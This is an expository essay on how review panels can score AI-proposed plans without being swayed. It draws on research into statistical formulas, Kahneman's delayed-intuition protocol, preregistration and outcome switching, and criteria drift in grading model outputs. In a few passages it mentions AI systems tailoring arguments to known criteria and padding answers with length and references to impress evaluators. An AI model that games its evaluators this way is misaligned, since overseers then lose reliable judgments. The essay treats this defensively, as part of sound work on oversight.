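In one group, the interviewee secretly answered the second half of the questions using a rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words. No interview broke down, and these interviewers found the conversation as useful as those who got honest answers did. In a second experiment, 64 students watched recordings instead, and 19 of the 32 who saw a wholly random interview thought it was real. Predictions in that experiment were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26), so the harm to accuracy did not recur, but it held when Dana and colleagues combined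 the two experiments.

A long argument by an AI system for its plan contains many facts of unknown value, and a reader can make a satisfying story out of nearly any of them. With a formula, a fact counts only if it raises a score on some criterion.

### Equal weights

A panel may be able to use a formula even if it does not know the right weights. Dawes found that the weights matter less than one would expect. He used test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college to predict how professors at Oregon would rate 111 graduate students. With equal weights, the prediction correlated 0.48 with the ratings. The admissions committee's judgments had correlated 0.19, though he could check those for only 23 students.

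He and Bernard Corrigan also tried random weights, making sure only that each factor counted in the right direction. The table compares these methods on four prediction tasks. The last column shows the results for weights fitted statistically to some cases and applied to others.

| Task | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
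| Grades of 90 students, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades of the same students, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did clearly better only where there were hundreds of cases. Dawes suggests having 15 to 20 cases for every factor before trusting them. By that rule, a panel with three criteria would need 45 to 60 past plans with known results.

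Equal weights do well because different sets of weights tend to rank things similarly. If X and Y are two uncorrelated factors on a common scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80. Dawes warns that this similarity generally holds only if the factors are not negatively related. When the correlation between X and Y is r, the two totals correlate (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r). That is 0.93 at r = 0.5, but it falls to 0.50 at r = −0.5 and to zero at r = −0.8.

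Plans that reach a panel are often good on one criterion and bad on another, because a plan that is both more expensive and harder to undo than its rival rarely gets that far. The choice then depends heavily on the weights, so anyone arguing for one of the plans has an obvious reason to push for weights that favor it.

### Delaying the overall judgment

Kahneman used both methods when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for recruits in 1956. Interviewers had been giving overall ratings, which predicted recruits' performance poorly. He had them score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty, and used the average.

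In Duke's interview *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, Kahneman recalls that the interviewers were close to mutiny, so he offered them a compromise. After completing the six ratings, they would close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the person would be. The average of the six ratings predicted performance better than the old interviews had, and to his surprise the closing judgment was just as valid. Combining the two predicted best. *Intuition vs. Science* (Junk, 2012) quotes Kahneman's verdict that the army had gone from "completely useless" to "moderately useful".

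Junk adds that the six scores seemed to strongly influence the closing judgment. Dawes suspected a similar effect in research on couples. The rate at which couples made love minus the rate at which they argued correlated 0.40 with their happiness in one study and 0.81 in another, where they rated their happiness after keeping count. Scoring first therefore seems to improve intuitive judgment partly by informing it.

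Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, turned the army's lesson into a procedure for company boards, the mediating assessments protocol. A board considering an acquisition lists a handful of key attributes in advance. The team that investigates the deal then rates how strongly the evidence on each attribute argues for or against it, without considering how important the attribute is. One rating should not influence another, so an impressive product demonstration should not raise the rating of the management. The board goes through the ratings one by one, and it discusses the deal as a whole and votes only when all of them are on display. Kahneman told The Washington Post, in an interview carried by the NZ Herald, that an essential purpose was "basically to delay intuition".

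One venture capital firm that uses the protocol bans any summary of the case for an investment until its committee has reviewed every rating. A panel could likewise hold back an AI system's accompanying argument until members have scored the evidence for each criterion.

Kahneman and colleagues advise against explicit weights. They write that executives reject weights because they make the decision mechanical and leave no room for intuition, including about how criteria interact. The concern about interaction is sound, because thin evidence matters less if the organization can drop a plan within a week, and a weighted sum cannot take that into account. But what executives will accept has no bearing on accuracy, and the research on formulas suggests that the final holistic step makes decisions somewhat less accurate. Kahneman and colleagues had no figures on the protocol's effects and expected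 a quantitative answer to take years, though the firm's members believed that the protocol had improved several decisions.

A panel facing a skilled advocate has a further reason to prefer the formula. If its members close their eyes and form an overall judgment, as the army's interviewers did with each recruit, they will be thinking about the AI system's best case, which they have just read, rather than about the option itself. The delayed judgment looks more attractive where nobody is arguing for an option, or where the criteria are new and probably incomplete. A panel can also combine the two by giving the delayed judgment a fixed share of the total, and the running example shows how much influence a given share would have.

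### The weights in the running example

Suppose the panel has practised with its rubric and settled on weights of 0.40 for evidence, 0.35 for reversibility and 0.25 for cost. It then receives a new AI plan that is very cheap but comes with neither contract terms nor a trial of switching away from it. Such a plan can score at most 3 on the anchored scale for reversibility.

| | Evidence (0.40) | Reversibility (0.35) | Cost (0.25) | Total |
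|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI plan | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2.40 + 1.05 + 2.25 = 5.70 |
| Plan in use | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2.40 + 2.80 + 1.00 = 6.20 |

The plan in use wins by half a point. To see how firm that result is, write R for the weight of reversibility and C for the weight of cost. Evidence drops out because the plans score the same on it:

AI plan's lead = R × (3 − 8) + C × (9 − 4) = 5 × (C − R)

The AI plan is ahead whenever cost weighs more than reversibility. If the panel moves an amount t from reversibility to cost, the lead becomes

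5 × [(0.25 + t) − (0.35 − t)] = 10t − 0.5

This is zero at t = 0.05, so moving more than five percentage points of weight reverses the ranking. Equal weights give an exact tie at 6.00, so they can't serve as a neutral way to settle a dispute here. Requiring a minimum lead before the panel switches plans adds some protection. If the required lead is half a point, the AI system's argument would have to shift ten percentage points of weight, which would swap the weights of cost and reversibility.

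If the closing judgment counts for a fifth of the total and the formula for the rest, and members' overall impression puts the AI plan g points ahead on a ten-point scale, the plan's lead is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2g. An impression 2 points in its favour produces a tie, and the panel would adopt the plan only at 4.5 points or more. If the closing judgment counted for a tenth, the threshold for adoption would be 9.5 points. A strong impression can therefore overturn a fairly close result when it counts for a fifth of the total, but hardly ever when it counts for a tenth.

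### What a floor adds

The panel can also set a floor of 4 on reversibility. The AI plan scores 3, so it fails whatever the weights, and arguing that cost matters more cannot change that. A floor suits a criterion on which failure would be intolerable. Kahneman and colleagues recommend something similar for what they call make-or-break assessments, which a board should do first. For a new technology, the board would check whether it works at all before considering its price. Checking the floor first also helps in a review of AI work, because if the plan fails, the panel has no reason to read the rest of the argument.

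But a persuader can still influence the score. Suppose the AI plan includes a letter from a supplier promising a replacement within three months at 8 per cent of the annual budget. The letter is not a contract, but a panel that likes the plan may treat it as one, lift the cap of 3, and give the promised terms a 6.

| AI plan's reversibility score | Total | Lead over plan in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
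| 3 | 5.70 | −0.50 | Fails the floor |
| 4 | 6.05 | −0.15 | Keep the plan in use |
| 5 | 6.40 | 0.20 | Keep the plan in use, as the lead is too small |
| 6 | 6.75 | 0.55 | Adopt the AI plan |

A generous reading of one document is enough to move the plan from failure to adoption without changing any weights. The panel should therefore tie a floor to something a person can check without weighing the argument, such as a signed contract. It should also use few floors, because each one can rule out a good plan that is slightly weak in one respect, as the honour-society contest showed.

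### Where the weights can come from

Neumann and colleagues (2021) list three ways to set weights besides making them equal: statistical analysis of one's own past cases, published research reviews, and expert judgment. Most panels will have to rely on expert judgment. Kuncel and colleagues recommend pooling the judgments of several experts, so panel members can each write down their weights before any discussion and then average them.

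People often assign percentage weights without considering the trade-offs they imply. If reversibility has a weight of 0.35 and cost has a weight of 0.25, one point of reversibility is worth 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.4 points of cost. The panel can check these weights by asking whether it would accept a plan that scored 7 points lower on cost in return for 5 more points on reversibility. If it would not, the weights are wrong.

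The spread of a criterion's scores also affects its influence on the total, which is why Dawes insists on putting factors on a common scale before adding them. Suppose practice plans typically differ by about 1 point on evidence but by 3 on cost. Evidence then moves the total by 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 and cost by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so cost has nearly twice the influence despite its smaller weight. The panel can rewrite the descriptions of what earns each score until the practice plans' scores vary about equally on every criterion, or it can adjust the weights to compensate.

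When members cannot agree, it helps to separate what they want from what is true of each option. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which opponents said caused worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets. Dawes recounts how Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were not plainly inferior to another. Any set of weights would have picked one of those eight, so much of the benefit came from scoring the options at all.

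### Cut-offs, comparisons and close results

A decision rule can compare a plan's total with a rival's or with a fixed cut-off. Dawes argues that most decisions of public importance are comparisons, since the aim is to find the best of several options. A comparison also cancels out general leniency. If an enthusiastic panel scores every plan a point too high, the ranking stays the same, but more plans may pass a cut-off. However, a comparison can select the best of several bad plans, which a floor or a minimum total would prevent. A cut-off is more practical when proposals arrive one at a time, provided the panel has set it using old cases. Even then, the panel can usually score doing nothing as an alternative.

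The required lead should reflect how unreliable the scores are. Suppose each score includes a random error with a standard deviation of one point. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the error in the difference between two plans then has a standard deviation of

√2 × √(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.83

If the plans were equally good, a single scorer would still put the AI plan ahead by half a point or more about 27 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores of four independent scorers would cut that to about 11 per cent. However, averaging does not reduce an error that all four share, and a persuasive argument that all four have read is likely to cause one.

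The panel also has to say beforehand what it will do when the result is close to the threshold. It might keep the plan in use, or ask two more people to score both plans and take the new average. It should not invite the AI system to elaborate, because the closest decisions would then get the most argument. Letting members adjust the total by feel is risky. In one of the studies Meehl reviewed, counsellors who knew a formula's prediction and then made their own tended to be less accurate than the formula, although the difference was only borderline significant. The formula did bring counsellors who were poor at predicting up to the level of good ones.

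### Testing the rule before exposure

The panel can find out where its rule is fragile before it sees the AI plan. It scores the plan in use, invents a few rivals with different strengths, and works out the result under several sets of weights. The table shows each invented plan's lead over the plan in use, which scores 6, 8 and 4. The first invented plan happens to have the same scores that the AI plan later receives.

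| Invented plan (evidence, reversibility, cost) | Chosen weights | Equal weights | Cost and reversibility weights swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap but hard to undo (6, 3, 9) | −0.50 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| Well tested, somewhat harder to undo (9, 6, 4) | +0.50 | +0.33 | +0.70 |
| Slightly worse to undo, better otherwise (7, 7, 6) | +0.55 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Cheap and easy to undo, barely tested (3, 8, 8) | −0.20 | +0.33 | +0.20 |

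With a required lead of half a point, the panel would adopt the third plan and reject the fourth under all three sets of weights. Its decisions on the first two depend on the weights, so those are the cases to argue about now. If members would never accept the first plan, they need a floor. If they are uneasy about rejecting the fourth, perhaps because the organization could try it cheaply and drop it, they may want a separate rule for small trials.

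Before members see any real plans is a good time to disagree about the weights, because nobody has a plan to defend yet. Members can still be biased, since they may already suspect that an AI plan will be the cheap one, and anyone who hopes to adopt it can ask for a heavier weight on cost. If each member separately writes down weights and reasons, such a request is at least visible.

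## Recording the plan and checking that it was followed

Once a panel has settled its criteria, weights and decision rule, it needs to record them so that others can check later whether it followed them. Scientists who publish their plans in advance create such a record, and other researchers have compared many of those plans with what the scientists then did.

### Plans in science

*Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* explains that readers can detect later changes to a preregistered plan by comparing it with the finished article, because the plan is public and dated before anyone has examined the data. Preregistration is mainly meant to prevent p-hacking, in which researchers adjust their analysis until the result is statistically significant, and HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), in which they present a pattern they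 found in the data as something they had predicted.

A pre-analysis plan is more detailed. It names the hypotheses, outcome measures and statistical model, and explains how the researchers will clean the data. Psychologists generally take preregistration to include such a plan, but economists do not, because the American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information and makes the plan optional.

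With a registered report, the journal can also commit to an article before any data exist. Researchers submit their introduction and methods, reviewers criticize them, and the journal can then accept the article in principle. Some journals began to offer this format in 2013, according to *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*.

A panel reviewing an AI plan has similar choices. A memo listing evidence, reversibility and cost as criteria is like a bare registration, and a rubric with weights and a decision rule is like a pre-analysis plan. For something like a registered report, the panel would have outsiders criticize the rubric before any panelist sees the AI's arguments, and whoever acts on the verdict would agree in advance to accept it.

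### Heart trials before and after registration

The most striking figures on registration come from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones. Registering a trial meant declaring its main outcome in advance.

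Much of this difference could be due to outcome switching, in which investigators replace the declared outcome with another that gave a better result. A useless treatment has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit on any single outcome. If investigators measure 12 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a significant benefit is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26 per cent. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 registered trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Investigators in almost half the trials might therefore have claimed success if they had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results.

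But nobody assigned trials to register or not, and in this sample registration coincided exactly with publication date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials faced tougher comparisons and found that about the same share used a placebo (60 per cent before, 64 per cent after). They could not rule out that better ordinary care for heart patients had left new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot conclude that registration caused the fall.

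### Bare registration and detailed plans

*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) compares economics studies preregistered with a detailed plan to those preregistered without one. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading journals. Of these studies, 83 were preregistered, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without. From the distribution of the results, they estimated how many times as likely a significant result was to be published as a non-significant one. A ratio of 1 would mean that significance made no difference.

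| Studies | Estimated ratio |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| All preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered with a pre-analysis plan | 1.38 |
| Preregistered without one | 2.09 |

Registration alone made almost no difference. Brodeur and colleagues also looked at results close to the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, where p-hacking should produce a surplus of results that are just significant. Among preregistered studies, the share of these near-threshold results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower in studies with a plan than in those without one.

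Several things weaken this evidence for detailed plans. The difference disappeared at the 10 per cent threshold. Studies with a plan also did not differ significantly from unregistered ones in the threshold test, so part of the contrast may come from something unusual about the 39 studies that registered without a plan. Researchers chose whether to write a plan, and careful researchers may have been more likely to write one. Brodeur and colleagues add that the pattern might not hold if journals made plans compulsory. This part of their analysis was not in their own preregistration, and they call it exploratory.

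The evidence from psychology is less encouraging. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 unregistered ones on related topics from the same years. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often justified their sample size with a calculation of statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, but they did not report a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. The larger samples could have hidden a fall in false positives by detecting more real effects, but the study gives no robust evidence that preregistration prevented p-hacking or HARKing.

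In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared the first hypothesis tested in registered reports with the first tested in 152 ordinary psychology articles. According to van den Akker and colleagues, the result was positive in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary articles. Parapsychologists used an early version of the format long before mainstream psychologists did. Wiseman and Watt (2026) note in *Study preregistration* that this version also produced fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

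A gap of 52 percentage points is hard to dismiss, but this comparison was not randomized either. Researchers may choose the format for ideas they doubt, such as a famous finding they want to retest. Reviewers can improve the study before it starts, and acceptance in advance leads to the publication of null results that might otherwise go unpublished. The format with the best record still offers a useful hint for a panel, which could have outsiders examine the plan while it can still change and decide beforehand what will happen to the result.

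### Undeclared deviations

Preregistration may achieve so little partly because researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. All but two deviated, and only one fully disclosed its deviations. A deviation does not prove misconduct, and strictly following a flawed plan would be bad judgment, but readers who did not compare the documents would have thought that nearly all of these studies went as planned. Even the people checking the plans found it difficult to tell what the researchers had decided in advance.

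In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked trials as five leading medical journals published them, covering all 67 that appeared over six weeks in 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol (the full plan of a trial) dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if they could not find one. One researcher listed the planned outcomes and searched the article for each of them, a second checked the work, and a senior colleague then checked it again. If an article declared a change to an outcome, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported, because there are often good reasons for such changes.

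Even by this generous standard, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies. On average, each article included 5.4 new outcomes that were not labeled as new. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Planned main outcomes correctly reported | Planned secondary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
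| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 2 | 2 |

The percentages for the last two journals are based on very few trials. The project also did not test whether the switches made treatments look better, but a 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite included eight studies of whether switching affected statistical significance. Those studies found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

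All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes, though the *New England Journal of Medicine* denied ever requiring authors to comply. Its editors said that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the registry entry. That comparison took the project's researchers between one and seven hours per trial, and a pre-trial protocol was publicly available for only 29 of the 67 trials. The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification was "not an altar at which to worship". They were right that plans can be wrong, but the guidelines only required authors to say what they had changed.

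### A paper on rigour and its missing plan

In November 2023, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by John Protzko and colleagues on whether preregistration and other rigorous practices make other researchers more likely to get similar results when they repeat a study. Four laboratories had spent six years testing each other's findings on 16 new discoveries. The Center for Open Science, in its announcement *the reforms are working*, reported that effects in the independent replications were on average 97 per cent as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50 per cent in earlier replication projects. The center promotes preregistration, and its director, Brian Nosek, co-wrote the paper.

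The paper stated that the researchers had preregistered all of its analyses, and it linked to the plan. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer checked this claim and report in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project originally set out to study a "decline effect", in which merely investigating a phenomenon makes it weaker. The researchers found no such effect and moved most of those results to a supplement. The paper instead presented measures of replicability that were not in the plan.

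In *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman (2023) describes searching the project's public files. She found analysis plans from 2018 and 2019, but neither seemed to describe the paper's main analysis of replicability. The files containing that analysis appeared about a year after the second plan.

The journal retracted the paper in 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Hullman, whom the journal had asked to review the case, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). According to the notice, the authors had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title, although the article said they had, and they had selected outcome measures and analyses "with knowledge of the data". The notice also cites incomplete reporting and misstatement of what the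 study was designed to test.

The retraction shows that a dated plan, a public link and authors who knew the subject unusually well were not enough to ensure that the plan was followed or accurately described. The false statement passed peer review, and *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* cited the paper as evidence that preregistration and similar practices can greatly increase replication. But the retraction does not show that the 16 findings were false or that preregistration is useless. The critics could make their case only because the old, dated plans were still available.

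### Keeping a record that someone can check

A panel reviewing AI output can build its record around these failures.

Before anyone opens the AI output, the panel saves one final, dated version of its criteria, weights and decision rule where members cannot edit it. The panel also sends a copy to the person who will audit the review. It should be clear which version counts. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes, all from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

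The recorded plan should be specific. Brodeur and colleagues contrast the registered outcome "health outcomes", which almost any medical result would fit, with "incidence of cardiac arrest". Vague plans can make researchers look more compliant. In the economics articles, 74 per cent of results matched a registered outcome when the registration was vague, compared with 68 per cent when it was specific. Brodeur and colleagues found little sign that specific wording by itself reduced p-hacking, so the main reason to prefer it is that it lets an auditor tell when a panel has broken the plan.

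| Entry in the plan | Too loose to break | Narrow enough to break |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Evidence and reversibility matter most | Evidence 0.40, reversibility 0.35, cost 0.25 |
| Floor | The plan must be reasonably reversible | Reject any plan that scores below 4 on reversibility |
| Evidence of reversibility | Suitable documents | Contract terms or a completed trial of the switch; otherwise at most 3 |
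| Decision rule | Switch if the AI plan is clearly better | Switch only if its total is at least 0.5 higher |
| Close results | Discuss further | If the lead is between 0.3 and 0.7, two more people score both plans and the panel uses the new average |

The date on an evaluation plan means little without a record of when reviewers were exposed to the AI's arguments. Brodeur and colleagues counted a study as preregistered if its entry came before the end of the trial, but only 29 of the 83 studies they counted had registered before the trial began. Reviewers may be exposed to AI output at different times, so the log should record when each person was exposed, what they read, and which version of the rubric was then in force. Hearing a colleague describe the AI plan in casual conversation also counts as exposure.

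The log should also state whether the AI system had access to the criteria, because a system that knows them can tailor its arguments to them. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites a study which found that close agreement between raters does not mean a rubric is hard to exploit.

For each criterion, each member records a score, the rubric description it matches, and the document and page that support it. Members score every criterion before anyone works out a total. Epstein, who draws on two centuries of practice in refereeing war games, also recommends logging a reason for each verdict, though he did not test the effect of doing so.

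Epstein also proposes, but does not test, an audit in which someone who did not write the rubric compares the plan with the verdict. The reasoning is sound, since an author who remembers what a criterion was supposed to mean may not notice that the panel applied it differently. The audit should come before the organization acts on the verdict. Goldacre and colleagues sent their letters after publication, and journals published only 23 of the 58.

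### Auditing the running example

Suppose the panel adopted the cheap AI plan from the earlier example by 6.75 to 6.20. The auditor starts with what she can check without reading the AI system's argument, which could sway her as it may have swayed the panel. The rubric is older than the first exposure in the log. The weights match the recorded plan, the sums are right, and the lead of 0.55 is above the required half point. The lead is also between 0.3 and 0.7, so two more people should have scored both plans. The log shows no sign that they did, so the auditor counts one undeclared deviation.

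She then reads the reasons for the scores and sees that a member has justified the AI plan's 6 for reversibility by citing the supplier's letter. The letter is neither a contract nor a completed trial, so the cap of 3 still applied and the plan should have failed to meet the floor. Finding this takes her a few minutes. If the score sheet had shown a 6 with no reason, she would have had to search the whole plan for what justified it.

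Some scores will be harder to settle. If a member gives the evidence an 8 and the auditor would have given it a 7, either could be right. Epstein's experiment suggests how much disagreement to expect from judgment alone. He had AI judges rule on 378 actions in nine games, using the same dice rolls each time. Running a judge again changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when it could only adjust a number from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number freely. Epstein warns that he has not shown that rubric grading behaves the same way. Still, an auditor would be wise to have a few old plans scored twice to learn how much honest scores vary.

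The same experiment shows why she should compare individual scores as well as results. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. A panel of people could also reach the expected total by being generous on one criterion and harsh on another.

### Signs that the panel did not follow its plan

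| What the auditor sees | What may have happened | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The final rubric is dated after the first exposure | Someone fitted the criteria to the AI output | Compare it with the last version saved before exposure |
| Weights, a floor or the required lead differ from the plan | The panel moved the standard towards the plan it liked | Recalculate with the recorded numbers |
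| A criterion in the plan is missing from the score sheet | The panel dropped it after the favoured plan did badly | Ask someone who has not read the argument to score it |
| The verdict relies on a merit that no criterion covers | The argument added a criterion | See whether the result holds without it |
| A reason repeats the AI system's claim and cites no document | The member scored the argument instead of the evidence | Apply the rubric's rule for missing evidence |
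| Scores changed after members saw the totals | Members worked backwards from the result they wanted | Restore the first scores and recalculate |
| The panel asked the AI system for more material when the result was close | It gave one side another chance to persuade | Use the scores from before the request |
| Nearly any verdict would have fitted the plan | The plan never restrained the panel | Report that compliance cannot be judged |

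A review that shows none of these signs may still have gone wrong. An auditor can't tell from the log whether a member read the AI plan at home before helping to write the rubric, and a member who has been persuaded can find a credible document to support a generous score. The signs also don't always mean bad faith. A panel may have had a good reason to drop a criterion. If it recorded the change and the reason at the time, the auditor should report a declared deviation and let whoever has the authority decide whether it was justified.

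## Why criteria written in advance can turn out wrong

A panel can follow its recorded plan exactly and still decide badly because the plan was wrong. Members have to describe a good AI output before they see the one they will judge, and there is a serious argument that people cannot do this well until they have looked at some outputs.

### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine practitioners grade a language model's output. All nine had experience building systems on such models. In their task, GPT-3.5 had to name up to three well-known entities in each of 100 tweets, describe each one in a sentence and leave out hashtags. The practitioners used a tool that suggested criteria, collected their verdicts of good or bad, and looked for automatic checks that agreed with those verdicts.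 They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine practitioners changed their criteria while grading. They added criteria when they met a kind of bad output they had not anticipated, and they reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had a rule that the extracted entities be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that broke it even once. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another practitioner noticed that the model sometimes dropped the symbol from a hashtag but kept the name, so that "#Nike" became "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule against hashtags was supposed to forbid, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

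Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before grading. Two practitioners graded a few outputs before choosing any criteria. This helped, but people who began this way still refined their criteria later. Shankar and colleagues also doubt that more time would have solved the problem, because people were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare grading with the law, where new cases keep arriving and judges never finish settling the standard.

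### Learning or accommodation

Some of these changes were clearly learning. Newly discovered faults had been faults all along, and the practitioner would probably have agreed to criteria against them if somebody had suggested these at the start. Clarifying the hashtag rule was also learning, because its wording allowed two readings. One practitioner wanted Nike left out, while another wanted it listed without the hash symbol.

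The change to the proper-noun rule is harder to classify. If the aim was to list well-known people and companies, an ordinary noun in the list is usually a mistake, and the practitioners may have lowered the standard because the model kept missing it. But requiring every entity to be a proper noun may have been too strict from the start, because a list with two useful names and one stray noun still has some value. If the practitioners would have wanted to relax the rule even for a model that followed it perfectly, they had learned something about the task; otherwise, they were making allowances for the model.

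One practitioner twice marked an output as failing, not because they thought it was bad but to stay consistent with earlier verdicts. A panel makes the same mistake when it applies a criterion it no longer believes in.

The study of nine people is enough to establish that criteria drift happens to experienced practitioners on a simple task, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent, and these participants had answered a Twitter post inviting people interested in the problem. All nine also started with a list of criteria proposed by a language model, typically deleting some items and adding one or two, rather than preparing criteria carefully. The study is therefore good evidence that people change hasty criteria when they see real outputs. Forty minutes with nine people is too little to support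 the broader claim that no criteria can ever be settled beforehand, though that claim is plausible for open-ended work.

A larger study found more stability. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate two sets of research ideas, typically about three weeks apart. Each set contained six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea, which was repeated without warning. The researchers' two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. On a ten-point scale, a change in one person's rating had to be more than 4.4 points to clearly exceed ordinary noise. However, the weights of originality, clarity and six other qualities in the overall ratings did not change significantly.

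This is somewhat reassuring for a panel that fixes its weights early, although its scores will still vary. But nobody was arguing for any of the ideas, and the study may have missed a change in weights. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and had it pick the ideas for the second round. Its new picks scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the repeated idea's rating rose by 0.44, so the higher scores are not evidence that the new picks were better. A panel that compares scores from different times could also mistake a change in how it rates for a change in quality.

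Accommodation can also happen when the written criteria stay the same. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators of AI answers merged several criteria into a few general impressions. They also treated length and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. A model can write a longer answer with more references without making it better.

### Rubrics written before and after seeing outputs

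Since 2025, AI researchers have measured how much looking at outputs helps in writing a rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics that language models wrote and then used to choose the better of two answers. The answer pairs came from JudgeBench, which covers difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and PPE, which records people's preferences between chatbots. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, and guessing would give 50.

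| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined against sample answers | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone did 10 to 16 points worse than no rubric at all. Letting the model see eight sample answers first recovered most of the loss, but the resulting rubrics beat having no rubric in only one of the four comparisons. Refining the rubrics produced the consistent gain. Whenever more than two of the eight answers met a criterion, the model split it into narrower ones. It then removed duplicates and any criterion that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and adjusted the weights for overlap. On JudgeBench, the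 average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to 20.

GPT-4o's result depended on the quality of the samples. It reached 73.3 per cent with samples from two strong models, but only 60.3 per cent when a much weaker model replaced one of them. A panel that practises only on poor plans may likewise write criteria that any competent plan would meet.

Language models wrote all of these rubrics, and people may be better at writing criteria before seeing any answers. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write short checklists for 1,147 pairs of answers from the instructions alone. Two experts drafted each checklist separately, and a senior reviewer kept what they agreed on. AI judges chose correctly 27 percentage points more often with these checklists than with model-written ones. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but missed unstated requirements, such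 as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

This is the best evidence here for advance criteria, because the experts deliberately wrote them without seeing the answers, and in many of the pairs the worse answer looked more impressive. But the team also spot-checked some of the checklists against other model answers, so its method is closer to trying a rubric on practice outputs than to writing one without looking at any.

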